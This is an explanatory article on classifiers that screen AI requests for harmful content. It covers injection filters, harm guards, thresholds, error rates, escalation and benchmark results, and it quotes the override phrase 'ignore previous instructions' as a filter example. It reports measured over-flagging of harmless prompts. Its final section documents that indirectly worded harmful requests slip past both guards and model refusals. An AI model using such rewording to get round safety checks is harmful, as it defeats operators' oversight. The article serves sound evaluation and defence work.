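# Safety filtering of harmful AI requests that carry no injection pattern: blocking and escalating to human review

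## Requests that are dangerous for what they ask

Safety filtering automatically checks requests to an AI system, and the system's answers, against a policy on harmful content. Most of these AI systems run on a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents the system has fetched as one stream of text, so a user can try to override the operator by writing new instructions. Much filtering is designed to catch such attempts. Other requests contain no attempt to override the operator but are dangerous because of what they ask for.

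Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. One visitor tells it to ignore its previous instructions and write a limerick about a cat. Another politely asks for a plan to move the proceeds of a fraud through a chain of companies without the bank noticing. The limerick is harmless, although the first visitor has tried to take control of the bot. The second visitor wants help with a serious crime but hasn't tried to override the bot's instructions. An injection filter, which looks for attempts to override instructions, should flag the first request and pass the second. A guard, which is a classifier that judges whether a request, an answer or a conversation breaks a content policy, should flag the second and pass the first.

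Measurements mostly support this, though the two kinds of filter overlap somewhat. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran Meta's injection filter, Prompt Guard 2, and its guard for harmful content, Llama Guard, on the same public datasets. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard flagged 97.4% and Prompt Guard 36.7%. On about 10,000 attempts to coax a model into revealing a password, Prompt Guard flagged 100% and Llama Guard 15.2%. An injection filter from ProtectAI flagged none of the harmful requests.

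Prompt Guard's 36.7% detection rate is surprising because the filter wasn't designed to judge harm. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) offers a likely reason, reporting that the larger version's score rises with the harmfulness of an instruction's wording. The filter seems to have become somewhat sensitive to harmful content by accident, but an operator who relied on it would still miss nearly two thirds of such requests.

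### What an injection filter looks for

According to Meta's documentation for the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* filter, a prompt injection uses text from users or third parties to make a model carry out unintended instructions, while a jailbreak is a malicious instruction meant to override the model's own safety features. Both often contain an injection pattern, which is wording typical of an attempt to override the system's instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions".

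The simplest filter compares each request with a list of such phrases. A regular expression, which is a formula for a family of strings, is a little more flexible. One rule can match "ignore", "disregard" or "forget" wherever "instructions" follows within a few words. These rules run almost instantly, and an engineer can easily see why a request matched, but they miss any wording that nobody thought to include. Operators have tried the same technique on harmful content, using a list of forbidden words instead of attack phrases. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, which describes a product of the network company Cloudflare, Radwan and Deschamps judge keyword lists useful for precise subjects but insufficient, because users can easily get round them and the lists take no account of context.

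A small trained detector learns from examples instead of relying on the list. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on ordinary web text, harmless prompts, and known injections and jailbreaks, and added synthetic attacks. The larger version has 86 million parameters, reads up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time and labels the text "benign" or "malicious". In the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta reports that the detector caught 97.5% of attacks on a private benchmark while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. But when Biswas set it to flag the same 1% of harmless prompts on a public dataset of direct injections, it missed 53% of the attacks. Detectors of this kind can miss overrides that contain no attack phrase, and they can flag harmless text that does contain one. On 339 innocent prompts containing trigger words, the ProtectAI detector flagged 46% and the two sizes of Prompt Guard flagged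 19% and 13%.

Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 states that classification is based on "only the intent to supersede developer or user instructions", whether or not the prompt is harmful, and that the models focus on explicit, known attack patterns. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* notes that the filter screens only prompts and is unsuited to judging a model's responses.

Meta publishes a separate model, Llama Guard 4, for harmful content. It has 12 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the larger Prompt Guard. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it receives a conversation and a list of harm categories, from violent crime to self-harm, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. Other firms also check for harmful content and injection separately. Groq, which sells access to models, offers Prompt Guard 2 for injection and OpenAI's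 gpt-oss-safeguard for content policies that the customer writes, according to Groq's *Content Moderation*. Cloudflare launched its content check first, using Llama Guard, and announced injection detection as a later addition.

Detecting prompt injection and detecting harmful requests differ more in what the classifier is told to look for than in the underlying technology. Groq's example policy for gpt-oss-safeguard covers prompt injection. It treats a command to ignore previous instructions as a violation and a normal task request as safe. Under that policy, a capable content model would have no reason to flag the money-laundering question. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), an empirical study of security, privacy and dual use, uses separate detectors. One checks whether a text tries to redirect the original task, another whether it tries to bypass safeguards to obtain unsafe content, and another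 whether a response contains substantive help with harmful behavior.

### Topic, purpose and what the answer would enable

People call a request dangerous because of its topic, the user's intent, or what the answer would make possible. Often only some of these reasons apply to a given request.

A request's topic is the easiest feature to identify from its wording, but it is a poor guide to whether the request is dangerous. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, includes a sample policy that marks a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history as safe and a question about building a pipe bomb as a violation. The policy distinguishes a request for help with harm from a "benign mention", which raises a sensitive subject for education, news, fiction or prevention. Guards sometimes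 miss this distinction. XSTest, one of the test sets in the comparison, checks for this with 250 safe prompts built around alarming words. Guards can also wrongly flag messages that contain no alarming words. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists an error in which the guard of that name labeled a message asking whether to invite a woman on a date as sexual content.

The purpose of a request matters most morally, but the text seldom contains it. Consider a question about how a family of ransomware (software that locks an organization's files for a ransom) spreads through a network without setting off alarms. A hospital's security engineer may ask it to detect the next attack, and an extortionist may ask it to carry one out. If both type the same sentence, a classifier that reads only that sentence must give both the same verdict, so it will treat one of them wrongly. Asking for a reason is of limited help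 because the extortionist can claim to work for a hospital. The evidence that would distinguish them is in the rest of the conversation, the account's history, and what each does next. *GLiGuard* acknowledges a version of this limit: a guard that reads each prompt independently never receives the earlier messages that make some harmless-looking prompts harmful.

Many policies judge a request by what the answer would enable, probably because this does not depend on the user's honesty. Meta's categories for violent and non-violent crime forbid content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" the crime, while its category for weapons of mass destruction mentions only enabling. *Hidden Risks of Jev* counts a text as harmless if it discusses a harmful topic without enabling harm. However, Llama Guard's categories also include specialized medical, legal and financial advice and erotic descriptions,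 which are prohibited for the content itself, whether or not it leads to a crime.

Judging a request by what its answer would enable has two difficulties. First, a guard that sees only the request has to predict the answer, and an innocent-looking request can produce a harmful answer. The usual remedy is to check the answer as well. Second, the engineer and the extortionist would receive the same useful details, so under a policy based on enablement the operator must either refuse both or serve both, depending on the material. Interpreting the request more accurately will not remove that choice, although a person with more context may sometimes be able to decide case by case.

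### Counting the errors

A guard typically produces a score, and a score above the threshold triggers an action. The following counts are invented and describe a day with 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 1%.

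At a false-positive rate of 1%, more than half of the people flagged in the table have done nothing wrong. Precision depends on the base rate, and test sets can overstate precision. In Fomin's benchmark, 47% of the items are malicious, whereas roughly 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot, are toxic.

Recall means little without the false-positive rate. Fomin also tested an injection detector from the company Deepset. It flagged 99.8% of the harmful requests, more than Llama Guard did, but also 82.4% of the harmless ones. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate and compare recall at that rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, and then kept it fixed. A threshold chosen for one classifier does not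 carry over to another. When Biswas fixed the same 1% rate for the injection detectors, the threshold was 0.028 for ProtectAI's and 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard, on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 would have made either filter far more permissive.

### What happens to a request

The score has no effect until the operator attaches a rule to it. The rule can allow the request, so the model answers as usual, or block it, so the system automatically withholds the answer. It can also trigger a fallback, which passes the flagged request to a less capable or more cautious model instead of refusing it. The operator can also escalate the flagged item to a person for a decision. Escalation can be a hold, where the answer or action waits for that decision, or a review after the answer, where the user receives the answer at once and a person looks at the conversation later.

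When the guard wrongly flags a harmless user, a block denies that user an answer and a hold delays it, while a review after the answer may have no effect the user notices, apart from some loss of privacy. When the guard is right, a block withholds the model's answer, and a hold does so at least until a person has decided. A fallback also withholds the original model's answer, though the substitute model may give a harmful one of its own. A review after the answer comes too late to withhold anything. Rules can also vary by kind of harm. Radwan and Deschamps give one example that blocks every prompt flagged as unsafe and another that only logs prompts in the categories for hate and sexual content, so that someone can review them. Their system stores the results of the analysis but not the text of the prompt, so a reviewer would need the application's own records to read what the user wrote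 before deciding anything.

### Refusal by the model itself

The model behind the filter has usually had safety training and may refuse a harmful request even without a guard. This refusal is a different layer from the guard's flag, which comes from a separate classifier whose threshold the operator can adjust without retraining the model. The refusal is part of the model's generated text and can vary from one attempt to the next. The operator also gets no signal of a refusal unless another component recognizes it, which is one reason some guards, such as WildGuard, report both their verdict on the request and whether the model refused it.

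A guard's recall can overstate the protection it adds, because the model may already refuse many of the requests the guard catches. Karne put 647 harmful requests to Google's model Gemma-4-31B, eight times each, and the model complied at least once on only 60 of them. A guard that flagged the other 587 and missed all 60 would have a recall of 91% without preventing a single harmful answer. Karne concludes that flagging a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. That is right if the aim is to stop answers, but less clearly right for escalation, since a person reviewing an account may well want to know what its owner tried to obtain, including the requests the model refused.

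## How a guard decides that a request is harmful

Most guards are language models retrained to judge text instead of replying to it. Many follow the plan that *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set out for the first version of Meta's guard. The request for help moving the proceeds of a fraud is a useful test case because it mentions no weapon, drug or violence.

### From a written policy to a score

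The operator's software inserts the request into a template with four parts before sending it to the guard. The first is an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI system's. The second is a policy that lists numbered harm categories and describes what is and isn't acceptable in each. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the format in which the guard must answer. Because only the instruction changes, one guard can judge both requests and answers. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI system suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard should pass the question and flag the reply.

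The policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The fraud request falls under criminal planning, which covers statements that could help people plan or carry out specific crimes and applies only where no other category fits.

The guard's verdict is a single token, either "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the operator can look up the probabilities of these two words at the point where the verdict is due. Inan and colleagues say only that the score comes from the probability of the first token. A common way to compute it ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

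score = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.24 for the fraud request, with the remaining 0.04 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.72 / 0.96, or 0.75. The same number follows from the logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u))

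Only the difference between the two logits matters. Equal logits give 0.5, and a lead of 1.1 for "unsafe" gives 0.75.

A guard set to write the more likely word answers "unsafe" whenever the score is above 0.5, so an operator who reads only the word is using a threshold of 0.5, perhaps without noticing. An operator who reads the score can choose a different threshold. A score of 0.75 means that the model gives "unsafe" three times the probability of "safe" as its next word. Three quarters of requests with that score will prove harmful only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities of harm match how often such requests prove harmful. The operator has to test for this.

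The score for "unsafe" doesn't show which category produced it. To get a score for one category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the template and ran the guard again, so six category scores take six runs. Some older moderation services return a score for every category at once, and the researchers used the highest of these as the overall score.

All this assumes that the guard uses the policy in its template, but it could instead memorize the categories it saw in training. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues deleted random categories that the text didn't violate from some training examples. In others, they deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. If an operator removes criminal planning from the list, a guard trained this way should pass the fraud request, even though fraud is a crime.

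### Guards with a fixed set of categories

Operators can change Llama Guard's policy, but the model was trained on examples labeled under one set of categories, and most operators use it with that set. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard from the Allen Institute for AI, followed in 2024. It classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, adds a label between safe and unsafe.

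The guards' training sets grew quickly. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark, lists 13,997 training samples for the first Llama Guard, 86,759 for WildGuard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. Inan and colleagues held back a quarter of the Llama Guard samples for testing.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent NVIDIA guard that extends this design. The guard has 4 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 3. Its default policy has thirteen core categories and some finer ones, including economic harm, which covers financial fraud and market manipulation. It also judges images, supports 12 languages and accepts an operator's own policy with the request. It returns only the labels in direct mode, while in reasoning mode it first writes a short explanation that applies the policy.

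The makers' own tests show what this breadth costs. They use F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Nemotron 3.5 averaged 0.85 on three established sets of text prompts and Qwen3Guard averaged 0.89. On answers, they scored 0.83 and 0.86. An operator who handles only text in common languages would therefore gain little from switching to Nemotron 3.5, but one whose users upload screenshots might gain a lot. Forms and scanned pages can cause false positives because they can resemble private data.

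Singh and colleagues found that direct mode was faster than Llama Guard 4 on text with a supplied policy. It took an average of 17 milliseconds to produce the first token and 33 to finish the reply, while Llama Guard 4 took 21 and 44.

### Guards that read the operator's policy

A fixed set of categories is awkward for an operator with unusual rules. A bank's chatbot may need to explain how money laundering works to staff who have to detect it, and a general crime category doesn't specify which explanations are allowed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets the operator write the rules. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator's written policy becomes the system message, and the model reasons about the text and ends its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. The bank could write a policy that allows general explanations but prohibits plans for laundering particular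 funds, and could change it later without retraining the model.

A guard can also return reasons with its verdict, such as the category and one-sentence rationale in Groq's example. These would help a person reviewing the flag, though a written rationale doesn't always reflect what produced the verdict.

Reasoning mode is slower because the guard writes its reasoning before its verdict. On a hypothetical server that produces 100 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning add two seconds. Singh and colleagues recommend direct mode for systems that must answer quickly and reasoning mode for audits and policy review.

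Reasoning may not make the verdicts more accurate either. On two benchmarks of custom policies, Nemotron 3.5 averaged 0.85 both with and without reasoning. This result covers only one small guard, tested by its maker, and a larger model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, whose smaller version has 20 billion parameters, may benefit more. Still, the result suggests that most of the gain comes from being able to supply a policy.

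Reasoning also makes the score less useful. Once the model has reasoned to a conclusion, the verdict token's probability is probably close to 0 or 1, which leaves the operator little room to adjust a threshold. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for a separate NVIDIA guard that can reason, described in *Nemotron Content Safety*, returns the verdicts and the model's raw output but no score. If the wrapper can't find a verdict in the reply, it treats the text as harmful.

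The division between fixed and supplied policies is not sharp. *TRACE* lists Llama Guard as not supporting custom categories, yet Inan and colleagues reported success with new policies placed in its template, without further training. They could also add two to four examples per category. Unlike Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no policy of its own, so *TWGuard* (2026), which compares guards on Mandarin prompts, used Llama Guard's template to test it. Any published result for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore depends partly on the policy the tester supplied.

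### An encoder that scores every label at once

Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are decoders, models that read text from left to right and write their reply one token at a time. GLiGuard, from Fastino Labs, is an encoder, which takes in the whole text at once and returns numbers instead of words. It has 0.3 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as WildGuard.

The guard's input is a list of tasks and their possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", with a marker before each label, followed by the text to be judged. The encoder combines information from all positions in the input, so the vector (a list of numbers) it produces for the marker before "unsafe" depends on that label, the other labels and the text. A small network turns each marker's vector into a logit.

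GLiGuard converts logits in two ways. To choose between "safe" and "unsafe", where exactly one label applies, it uses the two-logit formula given above. For its 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies, where several labels may apply, it converts each logit z separately into 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and keeps the labels that score at least 0.5. The fraud request could receive both "unsafe" and "non-violent crime" in one pass, whereas Llama Guard would need a separate run for each category score.

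*GLiGuard* reports that its model took 26 milliseconds to process a 64-token text on one NVIDIA A100, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. At 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. In batches of four, GLiGuard processed 133 texts a second and Qwen3Guard processed 8.2.

Software probably explains much of the gap. The developers timed the decoders with a standard research library, while companies in production usually run faster, specialized servers. In the same test, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was about as slow as the 8-billion-parameter version, which suggests that overhead affected speed more than computation did. Google's ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, needed only 85 milliseconds for the short text because it writes a single word. NVIDIA's figure of 33 milliseconds for Nemotron 3.5 is consistent with the same conclusion, although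 the inputs were different and the hardware may have been too.

A user who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice whether the guard took 30 milliseconds or 70. Artificial Analysis points out that an operator can also hide much of the delay by checking the request while the main model starts work. GLiGuard's speed matters more for cost than for delay, since the same hardware can screen many more requests. An activation probe, which reads the protected model's internal activations instead of the text, can cost even less to run.

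GLiGuard is nearly as accurate as larger guards on standard prompts. Its developers report an average F1 of 87.7 on five sets of prompts, against 88.0 for WildGuard and 88.7 for Qwen3Guard. GLiGuard and WildGuard were trained on the same collection of examples, and Qwen3Guard on about 14 times as many. Neither a larger model nor more data seems to improve results much on the usual benchmarks for this task. However, GLiGuard is an encoder and can't write a rationale, and its developers haven't shown how well it applies categories very different from those in its training data.

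### What the extra labels add

The extra labels can also change GLiGuard's verdict. The developers tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They compared the safety label alone with three versions of a rule that also turned the verdict to unsafe. The first applied if the model found any harm category, the second if it found any jailbreak strategy, and the third if it found either. The table gives F1 on five sets of prompts.

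| Rule for the verdict | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety label only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety + harm categories | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety + jailbreak strategies | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| All three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

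The harm categories raise the score by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, whose prompts are plainly harmful. They lower it by 4.0 on OpenAI Moderation, which has many borderline prompts. The jailbreak strategies add only 0.2 points on average. According to *GLiGuard*, the safety label already catches most prompts that contain a jailbreak. A detector of jailbreak strategies also has little to detect in a harmful request with no injection pattern.

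The pattern follows from the rule, because an extra label can turn "safe" into "unsafe" but never the reverse. Recall and the number of false positives can therefore only rise or stay the same. A set of plainly harmful prompts contains almost nothing to flag by mistake, so recall can rise with almost no loss of precision. On a mixed set, precision may fall. In an invented example, the safety label flags 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 harmless ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. If an extra label catches 4 more harmful prompts but wrongly flags 20 more harmless ones, recall rises to 84%, while precision drops to 68% and F1 to 75%.

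False positives are most common on borderline prompts because the labels react to single words. In the developers' examples, the guard labeled a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, and one about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. It labeled a request that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, and then asked it to act as a marketer, as unethical conduct. The guard has more than a dozen labels, and each adds another way to misclassify a harmless prompt.

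The developers chose the combination of safety and harm categories as their default because it had the best average on these five sets. They report the guard's main results on the same sets, so the gain of 0.7 points may be slightly overstated. The ablation switched rules on and off in one trained model, so it doesn't measure whether training on harm categories improved the safety label itself. The average F1 on answers was 82.7 with or without the harm categories.

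An operator can also use the safety label alone to decide whether to flag a request, and use the category only to choose which rule applies to it. A request flagged for self-harm can then be handled differently from one flagged for fraud.

### How developers make the training data

Every guard learns what counts as harmful from labeled examples, and examples of some harms are scarce. Inan and colleagues took human-written prompts from a public dataset, had one of Meta's models write both cooperative and refusing answers, and had in-house experts label each prompt and answer. Of the 13,997 prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning, but only 166 concerned illegal weapons and 89 suicide or self-harm. A guard trained on these examples could easily learn very little about weapons while learning a great deal about ordinary crime.

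Later developers filled such gaps with machine-generated labels and examples. GLiGuard's team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assign harm categories and jailbreak strategies to examples that people had labeled unsafe. Singh and colleagues added synthetic examples to human labels and public datasets to cover rare harms and material that is legally restricted or that annotators can't safely produce.

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because the people who know which questions are dangerous may not be free to say why. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept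 the list at a security classification that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic generated synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless, ran them through it and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency compared the scores with the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, that there were more than 300 prompts and that the company generated them instead of taking them from users to protect privacy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the prompts were also used to train the classifier, but Anthropic describes them only as test cases in its own account.

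In that test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Nearly three quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful. If there were about 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. With no errors on 80 prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as almost 4%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Anthropic nevertheless takes the result to suggest that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions.

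The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude conversations. After events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second step, called hierarchical summarization, reviewed flagged conversations in groups and correctly identified these as talk about current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. This result is encouraging, but a careful proliferator's prompts may be less blatant than the testers' were.

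Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-positive rate for that traffic. Even a very low false-positive rate could matter because harmful nuclear conversations are so rare. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms for 9 or 10 real cases, which makes it almost necessary to have a model or a person review flagged conversations with more context.

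### How the guards compare

Most published comparisons come from companies that make guards. Artificial Analysis made its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are among those ranked, though it says it carried out the analysis independently. It strengthened the comparison by testing every guard on the same 7,232 prompts, publishing the policies it wrote for guards that need one, and timing all but one guard on the same class of hardware.

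In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards, none of them made by their employer, Domyn. They presented the paper at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They used 79,331 English texts from four public datasets. The table shows results for six of the guards, first on the whole collection and then on the two smallest datasets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain only harmful requests. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published recall, precision and numbers of texts.

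| Guard | Parameters | Recall, all texts | False-positive rate, all texts | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, StrongREJECT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84% | 46% | 100% | 55% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8B | 77% | 31% | 99% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 74% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 8B | 69% | 25% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33% | 11% | 92% | 93% |
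| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 25% | 7% | 81% | 83% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. They put Qwen3Guard first and call guards such as Llama Guard dangerously conservative. But Qwen3Guard also flagged nearly half of the texts labeled safe, partly because the researchers counted its middle label as unsafe. Ranking by recall favors guards that flag more readily. NVIDIA's guard ranks first and Qwen3Guard fifth on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error.

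The collection also has little to do with requests for dangerous help. About 85% of it, including all the harmless texts, comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text fragments that a program scored for toxic language. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if its score was above 0.5, and the precision they measured depends heavily on that cutoff. For Qwen3Guard, it would be 97% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 34% with one of 0.7. They also removed cybercrime, weapons, terrorism and financial crime, which fell outside their definition of safety, so the test would not have included the fraud request.

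HarmBench and StrongREJECT are closer to the subject, but they supply only 257 of the texts after this filtering. Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, whose overall recall is low, each catch more than four fifths of the requests in these sets, so their poor overall results probably reflect policies that don't treat rude language as a violation. Qwen3Guard's 55% on StrongREJECT is harder to explain, and the researchers suggest only that it reflects a bias tied to the dataset. Neither set contains harmless requests, so they can't be used to measure how often the guards would flag an innocent user.

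Results for the same guards vary widely between tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Llama Guard models caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of the harmful prompts in its collection of attacks, whereas Fomin measured 97.4% on plain harmful requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), from another maker of guards, gives gpt-oss-safeguard an average F1 of 80.9 on harmful answers, close to WildGuard's 81.4 and Nemotron 3.5's 80.2. This score is hard to reconcile with a recall of 25% for the same model unless the policy and the test data matter at least as much as the model.

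A guard with a high F1 can also flag many harmless prompts. Mozilla.ai measured an F1 of 0.89 on WildGuard's test data for NVIDIA's separate reasoning guard, but it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, another set designed to provoke false positives. An operator choosing a guard would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of its own users' requests, labeled under its own policy, than from any of these benchmark scores.

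Small differences between guards mean little because the test labels are doubtful. When GLiGuard's developers reviewed its apparent errors, they found a request for a hit man that a benchmark had labeled safe and a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's license number labeled unsafe. Most of the harmful requests in these tests also state their aim openly. Recall drops when the same aim is worded indirectly, largely because guards, as Karne found, treat explicit wording as a sign of harm.

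## Why indirectly worded requests get past guards

People who want help with a crime can ask without naming it, by posing a hypothetical case, asking on someone else's behalf or giving a respectable purpose. A careful reader will still understand what they want. These requests have no injection pattern and lack the blunt vocabulary of most harmful requests in public test sets, so guards flag them less often. The protected model is also more likely to answer them, so the two layers tend to fail on the same requests.

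### The same request in three wordings

Karne measured both effects on the 647 harmful requests described earlier, which come from three public collections. A language model wrote two new versions of each request so that, together with the original, they covered three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly in neutral words, and the blunt version spells out the harm without softening it. Only 14 of the 647 originals counted as indirect, which suggests that the usual benchmarks rarely test this kind of wording.

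The comparison depends on all three versions containing the same request. The rewriting model and a second language model checked this, and two people reviewed a sample of 100 sets. One reviewer judged that the request stayed the same in 97 sets and the other in all 100. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit, as intended, in 88 and 83 sets, but they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The evidence on indirect wording is therefore more reliable than the evidence of any difference between direct and blunt wording.

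In eight attempts at each wording, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests at least once when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect.

Softly worded requests mostly got the help that the blunt versions asked for. To test whether an indirect request is simply a milder one that the model is right to answer, Karne graded the answers against the original request instead of the softened wording. The model refused 344 requests in their blunt version and answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, or 86%, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Two people who read a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

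The experiment is narrow in some ways. Every request was a single English message, sent without operator instructions. Karne repeated the main measurements on only one other model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which answered 27, 114 and 482 of the requests at the three levels. The rewriting model also refused to reword 29 candidate requests, mostly about biology, so the set has few requests in a field where missing one could do great damage.

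### Recall on the requests the model answers

As the wording softened, the model answered more requests and the guards flagged fewer. The table shows this for four text guards, each at Karne's fixed false-positive rate of 1%. It also separates the 307 indirect requests that Gemma refused from the 340 it answered.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect and refused by the model | Indirect and answered by the model | AUROC, indirect requests |
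|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |

Only recall on the requests that the model answers shows how many harmful answers a guard prevents. Overall recall can even rank two guards in the wrong order. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers 20. A guard that catches 70 of the refused requests and 2 of the answered ones has an overall recall of 72%. A second guard that catches 40 of the refused requests and 15 of the answered ones has an overall recall of only 55%, but it prevents more than seven times as many harmful answers. Similarly, in the table, Llama Guard 3 looks much better than gpt-oss-safeguard on blunt requests, but it catches only 4% of the indirect requests that the model answers,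 while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 55%.

Models differ in which requests they answer, so the operator has to repeat the measurement for each model it protects. This takes a few thousand sampled answers and a human or automatic judge to label them. Guards caught refused indirect requests 1.0 to 3.4 times as often as answered ones when the protected model was Qwen3-32B, compared with 1.1 to 6.4 times when it was Gemma.

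A guard can have a high AUROC, a common summary of accuracy, and still miss many harmful requests. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard's AUROC on indirect requests is 0.96, but it misses nearly half of them at the chosen threshold.

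Both figures can be true because AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, while an operator that can tolerate a rate of at most 1% uses only the first hundredth of that range. For example, a guard might catch half of the harmful requests at any false-positive rate up to 1% and 98% at any higher rate. Its AUROC would be 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.975. AUROC also combines the requests the model refuses with those it answers, and the refused ones raise the average because they tend to score higher.

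Loosening the threshold helps some guards a great deal. When Karne let each guard flag 10% of the harmless prompts, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 85 instead of 245. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Guards kept catching refused requests more often than answered ones at every threshold, as Karne emphasizes, but an operator whose flags only trigger a second check that takes few resources might accept ten times as many false positives to stop most of these answers.

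The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain than the others. Its scores after reasoning clustered so close to 1 that the threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne took a majority vote over three runs.

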